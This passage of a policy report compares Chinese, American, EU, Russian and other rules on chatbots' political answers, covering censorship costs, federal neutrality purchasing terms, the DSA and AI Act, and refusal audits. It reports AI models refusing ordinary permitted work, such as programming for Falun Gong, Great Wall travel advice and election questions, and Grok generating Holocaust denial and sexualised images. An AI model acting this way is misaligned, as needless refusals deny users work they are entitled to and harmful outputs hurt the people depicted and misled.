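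Proving intent would require other evidence, such as internal documents or training examples that reward insecure code for certain customers. The flaws are common beginners' errors, not backdoors known only to an attacker in Beijing. A saboteur would also have little reason to leave 59% of Chinese defence contractors' apps open to attack. None of this rules out sabotage, and a data leak harms customers just as much if the flaw was accidental.

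Uren points out that Hirundo sells the fix for the problem it reports. Hirundo has published the edited Qwen3-Coder for others to test. SecurityLab reports that an independent check cast doubt on the original findings. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports that the Qwen team had not responded by 1 November.

### The "stability tax"

People have predicted for years that censorship would hold back Chinese AI. The Decoder's *China's race to dominate AI may be hindered by its censorship agenda* said that a politically approved dataset from the Chinese government was far too small to train a capable model, and predicted that limits on data would become a competitive disadvantage. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots*, from 2024, compared four Chinese chatbots on their domestic platforms with versions on Hugging Face, a site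 where developers share models. It reported a trade-off between content control and the ability to answer open-ended questions, though all its test questions were political.

IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026) summarises an August 2026 article in East Asia Forum, an Australian policy publication, which argues that political control imposes a "stability tax" on China's AI ambitions. According to the article, a language model's value lies in open-ended language, which is what the government wants to control. Its evidence is that R1 refused or deflected about 85% of prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects, that the censorship persists when people run DeepSeek's models privately, and that consumers and large companies outside China still mostly choose American services.

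Most of this evidence concerns political answers and trust, and does little to show whether screening makes a model worse at mathematics or programming. Chinese models do well at both. Even in the article, according to IANS, R1 is described as outperforming its Western competitors in mathematics and coding. CrowdStrike found R1's code comparable in many cases to that of other leading models of its time, and CEIAS notes that Chinese models perform well on technical benchmarks.

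In April, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best models, which gives a loose upper limit on how much screening reduces a model's general ability. Unless DeepSeek would otherwise have been in the lead, all its disadvantages together, including any shortage of computing power or money, set it back about eight months, and screening can account for only part of that. The limit applies only to the skills CAISI tested and to a single company.

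DeepSeek's history also suggests that political screening does not greatly reduce a model's general ability. China Media Project described the company as producing globally competitive models even as it tightened political control with R1-0528.

### Popular with developers, less so with the public

Adoption varies by the group counted, and Chinese models lead among developers. Luria reports that they made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the past year, and that 70% of newly fine-tuned models start from a Chinese one. The coding tool Cursor and the legal software company Harvey both built models on Moonshot's Kimi, and Thomson Reuters' in-house model is derived from Qwen. Enough American firms now use Chinese models that congressional committees are investigating the practice.

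Political answers often matter little to these buyers. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* lists task performance and openness near the top of the factors that decide which model people choose. Price also matters, and a company can retrain a downloaded model if its answers cause trouble.

Consumers, by contrast, have been downloading the DeepSeek app less. According to IANS, estimated downloads fell from 171 million in 2025 to 35 million in the first half of 2026, a drop of about 59% in the yearly rate. Censorship may have put some people off, but the app also had unusually heavy publicity in January 2025 and more competitors afterwards. Australia, Taiwan and Italy have barred DeepSeek from government systems. Such bans can rest on worries about where the data goes, which would remain even if the model answered political questions frankly.

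Distrust is therefore the clearest commercial harm, and it mainly affects hosted services and sales to governments. Companies that release their model weights for free avoid much of this harm, but they also earn less from each user.

### Has anyone measured the cost of screening alone?

No published study has separated any loss of ability caused by screening from the effects of chips, money and data. Chinese and American companies differ in all of these at once. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, constraints on the industry and Beijing's priorities also push Chinese developers towards different goals, so a lower score on an American benchmark may partly reflect a decision to work on something else.

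Experiments on single models give partial evidence. Naseh and colleagues taught a small Qwen model to censor answers about Taiwan, and its mathematics and science scores hardly changed. Hirundo removed censorship from Qwen3-Coder, and the edited model built working apps on ten other programming tasks as often as the original. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered biology models also kept their unrelated abilities. Together, these results make it unlikely that teaching a model to avoid political subjects greatly harms its mathematics or coding, apart from the disputed effect on the security of its code.

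None of these experiments filtered politics from the trillions of words that a large model learns from. None accounted for the staff who write test questions, or the weeks a company spends adjusting a model until provincial officials accept it. The usual benchmarks also contain little history, journalism or political analysis, the fields where screening is most likely to hurt, so a model could become much less useful to a historian without scoring any lower on a coding test.

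There is also little evidence on how often models refuse harmless questions. Companies do not publish the questions they use for China's over-refusal test, and the audits by Pan and Xu, Vals AI and Aleph Alpha concentrated on sensitive subjects. CEIAS came closest. It asked about cuisine and education in 36 countries and got clear answers, but it measured whether models brought China into their answers, not how often they refused.

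The programming studies measure refusals of harmless work, but only for politically sensitive requests. R1 refused 45% of ordinary programming tasks when they were for Falun Gong, though it carried out such tasks for other customers. SimIS's *What's in America's Code?* reports that in Booz Allen's test, the four Chinese models refused between 8% and 80% of the tasks that touched on subjects sensitive to Beijing. Such refusals could be a serious problem for a Tibetan charity, but might not affect a bank in Toronto at all.

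A better test would use pairs of ordinary requests that differ by one detail. One request could ask for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, which DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu. The other could ask about a section that, unlike Mutianyu, has no inscriptions praising Mao. If researchers drew several thousand such requests from what people type, in Chinese and in other languages, the difference in refusals would show how often political screening interferes with everyday use.

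## United States: political neutrality as a condition of federal purchase

American companies can launch a chatbot without a federal check of its political answers, which Chinese regulators require. The US government instead sets conditions on the models it buys. On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles".

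### The two principles

Truth-seeking means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritizes historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and indicates uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality means that it does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

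That exception considerably weakens the neutrality rule, because vendors can comply by disclosing the model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. On a plain reading, a company could instruct its model to favour trade unions and still comply if it published the instruction.

The order gives three examples of bias without naming any company. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures, as Google's Gemini did in February 2024. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third produced an answer saying that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order's principles apply to models that produce text, although two of the three examples concern images.

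The order's definition of DEI covers both the suppression of facts about race or sex and the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model can explain systemic racism to a user who asks about it. But a user might ask why house prices differ between two Chicago neighbourhoods, and the model might mention that lenders once refused mortgages in Black areas. Officials could disagree about whether that is relevant history or an ideological judgment the user did not request.

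The order binds the heads of executive agencies, military departments and government-owned corporations. It places no duty on companies that don't sell to them, and it says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" what models do in the private market. A vendor that breaks the contract terms gets a reasonable period to fix the problem. If the vendor doesn't, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system.

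### What vendors must disclose

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) took 141 days to issue guidance that was due in 120. Its director, Russell Vought, sent agencies *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) on 11 December 2025. The guidance set a deadline of 11 March 2026 for agencies to update their purchasing policies, and it expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

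Every vendor must supply its acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, system or data, guides for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. These are mostly documents that large developers publish anyway. An agency that wants more assurance, for example because the public will use the chatbot, can also ask about:

- steps in pre-training and post-training that affect how factual the answers are;
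- hidden instructions, especially on questions where information is incomplete or open to interpretation;
- the kinds of output that filters block;
- training or development outside the United States;
- changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government;
- the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests.

Answers to the question about other governments' rules would reveal changes a Chinese developer made for the CAC. Read literally, the question also covers changes an American company made for the European Union or California.

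The guidance covers training data only through these disclosures. OMB doesn't limit how much ideological material a corpus may contain or ask anyone to sample it. It sets no numerical test for answers either. Vought mentions pairs of political prompts as one way a vendor might test for bias, but doesn't specify how many questions to use or what score would pass. China's standard sets pass marks for both data and answers, while an American vendor only has to give an agency enough information to form a judgement.

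Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for relying on vendors to evaluate themselves and for barely scrutinising existing contracts. Under the guidance, agencies should amend those contracts "to the extent practicable" and before using any option to extend them. The guidance exempts models that agencies obtain under a free open-source licence. It also exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles there.

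OMB gives the disclosures some legal force by saying agencies should label them "material to eligibility and payment". The label makes it easier to end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. It may also expose vendors that overstate their model's neutrality to the False Claims Act, under which a contractor that knowingly makes a material false statement to get paid can owe three times the government's loss.

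### From draft clause to contract

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, spent much of 2026 turning the principles into contract language. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), banned contractors from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments but left out the order's exception for judgments the user can see. The draft also restored the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion that OMB had dropped when it restated the neutrality principle.

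The June draft was even stricter: it would have required contractors to "ensure" that a system followed the principles, while the March draft required only "commercial efforts", according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. No developer can guarantee the content of every answer, because a model words its replies differently each time. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with serious objections to the draft.

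GSA then conceded most of these points. The final clause, which Will (2026) describes in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, took effect on 19 October 2026.

| Subject | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure the system follows both principles | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model factual, accurate and objective |
| Partisan or ideological judgments | Contractor must not intentionally encode them | No explicit ban |
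| Government tests | At any time, using benchmarks it need not disclose | Automated checks, including for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Cost of removing the system | Contractor pays reasonable costs | At most 25% of the affected order |

Contractors must also report within seven days any change that materially increases bias in a model's output. Without an agreed measure of bias, a company has to decide for itself whether an update must be reported.

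The clause covers chatbots, agents and office software in which a language model is an important feature, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It does not apply to AI that a contractor uses only in its internal systems.

The Pentagon has kept closer to the original wording than GSA has. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes a memo of 20 October that calls compliance mandatory and gives purchasing staff three templates: a form for choosing what a vendor must disclose, instructions for bidders, and contract language. Staff can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. The memo came seven months after OMB's deadline for updating policies. Its templates still refer to the "Unbiased AI Principles", a term that GSA had mostly removed three weeks earlier. A company that sells the same model to the Pentagon and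 GSA may therefore have to meet two different descriptions of neutrality.

Neither Harper's article nor Will's account of the final clause mentions a vendor that lost a contract over the principles. Burr & Forman note in *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* that the government broke publicly with Anthropic in early 2026, shortly before GSA released its first draft. That dispute was about Anthropic's limits on military uses of its models, not the neutrality rules.

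### Arguments for and against the rules

The supporters' simplest argument is that any customer can decide what to buy. An agency that wants a chatbot to explain tax forms doesn't need one that volunteers opinions on race or abortion, and taxpayers of both parties pay for the chatbot. Trump put this more aggressively at the signing, saying that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

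Some evidence suggests that AI models lean to one side politically. In 2025, political scientists Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had about 10,000 Americans rate answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. The study measured perceptions rather than accuracy, and an accurate answer can sound partisan to someone who dislikes the facts. But a buyer that wants broad public trust still has reason to care about perceived bias.

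Critics mainly object that the terms are vague. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* asks what freedom from "ideological dogmas" means in practice. In Will's *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes a similar point about "unsolicited ideological content". McSherry supports testing models for bias but worries that officials could label some content ideological and refuse to work with a company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another rights group, thinks the final clause leaves less room for political misuse than the drafts did, though an official could still use it to pressure a vendor.

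This objection applies whichever party is in office. GSA's clause does not define ideological content, so a later administration could use the same words against models that question its climate policy.

People also disagree about whether the rules will affect those who never use a government chatbot. A vendor can comply with little work by adding a hidden instruction to the government's version, which leaves the public version unchanged. OMB's guidance allows for this, since it lists customisable instructions among the controls an agency can ask about. But if the vendor retrains the model, the change affects everyone who uses it. A company that fears losing federal business may prefer to retrain, because an instruction does not reliably override what a model learned in training.

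### What the First Amendment allows

A law that required every chatbot to be politically neutral would probably fail in court. The First Amendment bars the government from restricting free speech, and the Supreme Court applies it to a publisher's choice of what to print. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority reasoned that Texas could not interfere with how large social media platforms select posts just to achieve a better balance of views. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without a final ruling, but a neutrality mandate for AI would have much the same purpose as the Texas law.

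It is less certain that a chatbot's output counts as its developer's speech. An editor chooses each article, whereas nobody at OpenAI reads an answer before the user does. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Developers have a stronger claim that the rules they write, such as an instruction on how to discuss abortion, are their speech, and a neutrality mandate would target those rules.

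The government has more freedom when it spends money. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Court let the government fund family planning services on the condition that the funded projects did not counsel patients about abortion. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Court upheld a law that required officials to consider "general standards of decency" when awarding arts grants. Vague wording is therefore less of a legal problem in funding decisions than in laws that punish people.

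That freedom has limits. *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) protects contractors from losing government work in retaliation for what they say. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court struck down a rule that groups receiving money to fight AIDS had to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could decide what the money paid for, but could not use it to control a group's speech outside the programme.

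A contract term that covers only the copy of a model an agency uses looks like an ordinary product specification, whereas cancelling a contract because a company's public chatbot criticised the president would look like retaliation. The executive order is harder to classify because agencies may buy only models "developed in accordance with" the principles, and a company usually develops one model for all its customers.

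*Lawsuit targets Trump administration's anti-DEI federal contract policies* (Miller, 2026) reports that a group of states sued in June 2026 over federal terms that penalise contractors for diversity programmes. The states argue that contractors have to guess which activities the government will punish. The case concerns employers' conduct, so a ruling would not settle what the government may require of a model's answers.

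### How companies measure even-handedness

Since the government has set no test, the most detailed measurements come from the developers. In November 2025 Anthropic published an evaluation using 1,350 pairs of prompts about 150 political topics. Each pair sets the same kind of task from opposite sides, such as writing an essay for stricter gun laws and writing one against them. A judge model compares the two answers for depth, engagement and quality of argument.

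Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. With 1,350 pairs, a score of 94% has a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a one-point gap between two models is too small to be meaningful, but Llama's score is clearly lower than the others. Sonnet 4.5 was also the main judge, so it graded its own answers, though Anthropic checked some of the results with other judges, including GPT-5.

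The score measures whether two answers match, so two equally poor answers get a perfect score. Anthropic therefore also reported other figures. Sonnet 4.5 refused only 3% of the requests but acknowledged opposing arguments in just 28% of its answers.

Matching answers can also conflict with the order's requirement of truthfulness. A model that wrote equally persuasive essays for and against the claim that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election would do well on even-handedness and badly on accuracy. The pairs also follow the main divisions in American politics, so they miss other kinds of unequal treatment. Sonnet 4.5, for example, wrote protest flyers about Trump for the Oversight Board but refused to write any about Xi Jinping.

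OpenAI's test, from October 2025, has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A judge model checks each answer for five faults: stating a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's view, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than the company's earlier models. The models stayed close to neutral on mild questions, and strongly worded liberal prompts biased their answers more than strongly worded conservative ones did.

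OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT answers showed any political bias. The estimate covers all answers, including recipes and computer code, so it is a poor measure of how the model handles political questions. At a rate just under 0.01%, a service that gives a billion answers a day would produce almost 100,000 biased ones.

Neither test shows that the executive order changed a model's answers. Both appeared after Trump signed it, but the companies had begun working on political bias earlier. Anthropic says it has trained its models to be even-handed since early 2024, and Meta announced in April 2025 that it was trying to correct a left-wing lean in Llama. Researchers could get better evidence by putting the same political questions to a model's public version and the version an agency uses. If the answers differed, the purchasing rules would be a likely cause. If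 both versions' answers had changed since July 2025, researchers would still have to separate the order's influence from that of customers, competitors and ordinary retraining.

### A proposal to bar Chinese models

Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives, want the government to exclude Chinese models because of their origin. Their committees published a joint report on 20 November 2026 under the heading *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026). It recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open-weight models to replace them.

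The chairmen's main comparison is with Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese telecoms equipment makers. In the foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that small American carriers kept buying this equipment after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked well, and that Congress later had to pay to remove it. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the investigation focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the owner of the coding tool Cursor. The companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

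The comparison is imperfect because a carrier has to send workers to replace equipment on its towers, whereas a company can often switch models by changing its software, though it loses any retraining it has paid for. A more immediate obstacle, according to the committees' own findings, is that no American open-weight model matches the Chinese ones on price and performance.

The chairmen's case covers security, Chinese state support and the copying of American models' abilities as well as political answers. One finding is that Chinese models' behaviour can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This concern fits the disputed results on insecure code.

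A ban based on origin would be a poor substitute for a neutrality test, though it would be easier to apply. It would exclude GLM-5.3 Flash, even though that model answered frankly about human rights in China, and might still allow Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2, an American model that sometimes repeated the Chinese Communist Party's position.

GSA's March draft would have required contractors to use only "American AI Systems". The final clause still contains some requirements on foreign control, but contractors need not pass them on to subcontractors for fully open models, whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. This exception does not cover models with only public weights, such as DeepSeek's. The chairmen's proposal could reach further if it covered the tools a contractor uses internally, which GSA's clause does not. A contractor might then have to find out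 which model its coding software was built on, and the committees found much of this use hard to track.

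## European Union: illegal content and risks to public debate

The American neutrality terms bind companies that sell to the government, while European Union law covers AI services offered to the public. EU law does not, however, require officials to approve a chatbot's political answers before launch. The *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, regulates online services that carry, store or search for information, and the AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems and the models behind them.

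### What counts as illegal content

The DSA defines illegal content as anything that breaks another EU law, or a national law that is compatible with EU law, so the same post can be a crime in one member state and lawful in another. Its examples include terrorist content, illegal hate speech and images of child sexual abuse. Unlike China's standard, the DSA does not list forbidden opinions. An authority that orders a service to act against a post must name the law the post breaks.

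Article 8 bars governments from making services monitor everything their users post. Instead, the Act relies heavily on notices, which anyone can submit. A company is not liable for a post it hosts until it knows the post is illegal. A detailed notice can count as knowledge if the illegality is clear without close legal study, and the company must then act quickly to avoid liability. A cautious company has reason to delete a doubtful post, because leaving it up could be expensive.

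A company that removes a post must tell the user which law or company rule it broke and whether software made the decision. Users of social networks and other online platforms have at least six months to complain to the company for free, and a human must supervise the outcome. They can also go to court or to an independent dispute body, though the dispute body's rulings do not bind either side.

### Lawful speech as a systemic risk

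Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess "systemic risks", including the spread of illegal content and "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". They must then take reasonable and proportionate steps to reduce those risks, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover if they don't.

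These duties extend to lawful speech, since a false rumour about a polling station can disrupt an election without breaking any law. But companies must also consider harm to fundamental rights, including whether they are removing too much. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) covers both freedom of expression and civic discourse, but the Act doesn't say how to balance them.

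The *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) give more detail on elections. They recommend that generative AI draw on official sources for election information, cite those sources accurately and warn users about possible errors. They also recommend that companies test their systems before release, measure the accuracy of election answers and filter out prompts that break their own election rules. The guidelines are advisory, and include a recommendation that companies protect free expression while following them.

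### When a chatbot falls under the Act

The EU adopted the DSA shortly before ChatGPT appeared. The law was written for services that carry other people's information, so it does not clearly cover a program that writes its own answers. Web search brought ChatGPT within the law's scope. The European Commission designated it a very large online search engine in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, dated 31 August 2026. The reason, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, is that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that can answer prompts by searching the web. Its search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). The extra duties that come with the designation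 start in January 2027.

It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) explains that a request to name the candidates in a local election should fall under the Act, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its risk assessment. They add the assessment could examine anything from training data to the ranking of sources.

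The Commission could have called ChatGPT a platform, but Stan points out that this would have implied that its answers are other people's content, for which a host is usually not liable. China's Interim Measures had already made the provider responsible for the answers.

A chatbot can also come under the strictest rules as part of a larger service. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reports the Commission's view that the DSA can apply to AI models built into a service it has already designated. Grok, which xAI built into the social network X, is one example. The DSA does not apply to someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, because they are not providing a service to anyone.

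### The AI Act's duties on data and risk

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Developers of older models have until August 2027. Under the Commission's template, developers must list the main types of data and, for text collected from the web, the top 10% of domains by amount of content. They must also describe in general terms how they removed illegal content, for example with keyword lists or classification models. Unlike China's standard, the template sets no pass mark or sample size.

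The duty also covers open-weight models such as DeepSeek's and Qwen if their developers offer them in the EU. However, the template has no question about lawful material that a developer removed for another government, so a Chinese company could complete it without mentioning political filtering. A US agency, by contrast, can ask a vendor about such filtering.

Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for systemic risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its preamble lists harm to democratic processes and the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content" among the possible risks. The code of practice that many developers use to show compliance is narrower and requires them to assess help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons,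 loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation could include deceiving voters on a large scale, but expressing an unpopular opinion does not by itself make a model a systemic risk.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

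Neither law requires a developer to remove lawful political views from training data. A company could still filter them out to reduce an election risk, though an output filter or a hidden instruction would be an easier way to fix a wrong answer.

### Three answers under the same rules

Suppose a chatbot tells one user that the Holocaust never happened, tells another that the government is corrupt and incompetent, and gives a third the wrong date for an election.

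**Holocaust denial.** This answer is the most likely to be illegal. Germany and France make Holocaust denial a crime, and a 2008 EU decision requires every member state to punish it at least where it is likely to incite violence or hatred. But these laws concern public statements, so an answer that only one person sees may not be an offence. Grok's answers on X are public. In November 2025, Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection, and Paris prosecutors added the post to an existing investigation of X. A company that runs a very large service must also assess the risk that its chatbot will spread such content, whether or not anyone prosecutes a particular answer.

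EU law protects chatbot answers that criticize the government, and neither the DSA nor the AI Act gives officials grounds to suppress them. Turkey, by contrast, blocked answers in which Grok insulted its president. The protection is weaker where national law is stricter. Germany allows up to three years in prison for insulting a politician in a way that could seriously hinder their public work, and the DSA's definition of illegal content includes national offences of this kind. False factual claims can also be unlawful. In September 2025 a Hamburg court temporarily barred xAI from spreading Grok's claim that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. A company might likewise have to defend a chatbot's claim that a minister took a bribe, because that is a factual claim, unlike the opinion that the government is incompetent.

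If a chatbot gives the wrong voting date by mistake, the error probably breaks no law in most member states, so an authority would have no illegal content to remove. But if the chatbot is part of a very large service, repeated mistakes are a risk to elections that the company must reduce. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests connecting the model to information from the electoral authorities and checking its accuracy. A company could also prevent the error by programming the chatbot to refuse every question about voting, but then users would not get the correct date either.

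### The investigation of Grok

The main test of these duties for a chatbot began on 26 January 2026, when the European Commission announced an investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). X users had been asking Grok to undress people in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexual images of children.

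The Commission is examining the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's well-being. It is also checking whether X should have sent it a risk assessment before launching Grok's functions. None of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, though Vergnolle argues that they should have, because Grok is either part of X or a related system. One report rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

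The investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, a little over ten months after it began. Such cases are slow, as the proceedings against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram show. They began in April 2024 and have so far produced only preliminary findings (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can now read the Commission's evidence and reply before any decision on a fine, which would come more than two and a half years after the case opened.

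The Commission also fined X €120 million in late 2025, in a separate case that did not concern Grok. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that regulators objected to X's blue checkmarks as a deceptive design. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's proposals to correct the breaches, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X is still asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support X.

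The Grok case offers little evidence so far of how the Commission treats a chatbot's political opinions. Even a fine would not show this, because the images at issue are among the clearest examples of illegal content. Vergnolle sees the case as a minimum test for regulators, and doubts that those who fail it could deal with disputed harms such as disinformation.

### Do the rules suppress lawful speech?

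Critics argue that vague risk duties and large fines push companies to suppress more than the law requires, much as Chinese firms have reason to block too much. Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee made a similar argument against the DSA in a July 2025 report. They cited a Commission workshop exercise that classed the phrase "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech. In the exercise, the phrase accompanied a picture of a woman in a hijab captioned "terrorist in disguise". That context makes the classification less surprising, though a court might still have found the post lawful.

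Research on social media shows that companies remove much lawful speech. The Future of Free Speech, a research centre that opposes broad speech restrictions, studied comments that disappeared from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden in 2023. Its legal reviewers judged between 87.5% and 99.7% of them lawful, depending on the country and platform. These figures do not show that European law caused the deletions, because companies also delete spam and enforce their own rules, and page owners can remove comments.

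Defenders of the DSA reply that users can demand reasons, appeal and go to court. According to the Commission, independent dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in about half of the cases they closed between January and June 2025. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than most, so the overall error rate is likely to be lower.

This reply is much weaker for chatbots. The duties to give reasons and handle complaints apply to restrictions on information "provided by the recipient of the service", meaning the user, but a chatbot's answer comes from the company's model. The complaint system also covers online platforms but not search engines, and the Commission has classified ChatGPT as a search engine. A user could argue that a blocked question is information they provided, but someone who just gets a refusal has no clear right to an explanation or an appeal. OpenAI can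 challenge the Commission in court, but it has little reason to do so on behalf of a user whose question its model refused.

Several studies have found that chatbots avoid questions about European elections. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, two groups that investigate automated systems, questioned Microsoft's Bing Chat about the October 2023 elections in Switzerland, Bavaria and Hesse. It gave evasive answers 40% of the time. About a third of its answers contained factual errors, including wrong election dates, so answering more often would also have misled more voters. In a later study, AI Forensics found that Google's Gemini refused nearly all election questions, while Microsoft's Copilot blocked them far more often in English than in German. Such a large gap between languages suggests uneven filtering rather than a considered judgement about risk.

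The DSA was not necessarily responsible for these refusals. Google introduced its election limits in the United States and India before extending them to other countries, which suggests a general fear of embarrassing mistakes. Companies also had commercial reasons to be careful while their models still made many errors.

Clearer evidence of official pressure comes from the Netherlands. Before the October 2025 election, the Dutch data protection authority gave four chatbots the profiles of imaginary voters whose views matched particular parties. In 56% of cases, the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks–PvdA first. The authority urged companies to stop their chatbots from giving any voting advice. It had good reason, since the advice was often wrong, but it was asking for chatbots to refuse a lawful request.

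OpenAI's new duties will allow a better test. Researchers could ask ChatGPT the same election questions from inside and outside the EU, before and after January 2027. If refusals rose only inside the EU, the DSA would be a likely cause. They would also need to check the accuracy of the remaining answers, because a company might meet its duties by correcting wrong dates without refusing more questions.

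## Russia, India and Turkey: other government restrictions on political answers

Russia, India and Turkey have also tried to control what chatbots say about politics, but their rules are much less detailed than China's. Russian companies' chatbots refuse many political questions, and the government is preparing a values test for models whose developers seek official status. India told platforms to get permission before launching unreliable models, but dropped the demand two weeks later. Turkey blocked answers that Grok had already posted on X. None of the three is known to make developers check their training data for political content, although Russia has not finished writing its rules.

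### What GigaChat and YandexGPT refuse to discuss

The main evidence about Russian chatbots comes from *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, which researchers at Ghent University published in 2025. They compared 14 models from five countries, including GigaChat, made by the state-controlled bank Sberbank, and YandexGPT, made by the search company Yandex. They gave each model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a name, using the names of 2,371 politicians, diplomats, soldiers, activists and political scientists. They prompted each model in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported.

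Refusals made up 3.3% of the 156,486 replies. The paper describes the rates for GigaChat and YandexGPT in Russian as "very high", and both models refused most often when asked about people born in Russia. Lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation, because a Russian company should have more Russian-language text about Russian politicians than about almost anyone else. However, YandexGPT also refused often in Spanish, which a policy aimed at Russian readers would not explain.

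The researchers took error messages and identical apologies as signs of a filter outside the model, and refusals with varied wording as a sign of the model's training. GigaChat and YandexGPT both gave stock replies, and YandexGPT also gave refusals with varied wording more often than most models did. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, the son of the former US president, YandexGPT replied that many websites had information on the topic and linked to Yandex's search engine.

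Some of the varied refusals may be harmless, because the count includes replies in which a model said it did not know the person. Invented biographies made up another 8.8% of replies. The researchers did not count these as refusals and left them out of the rest of the analysis.

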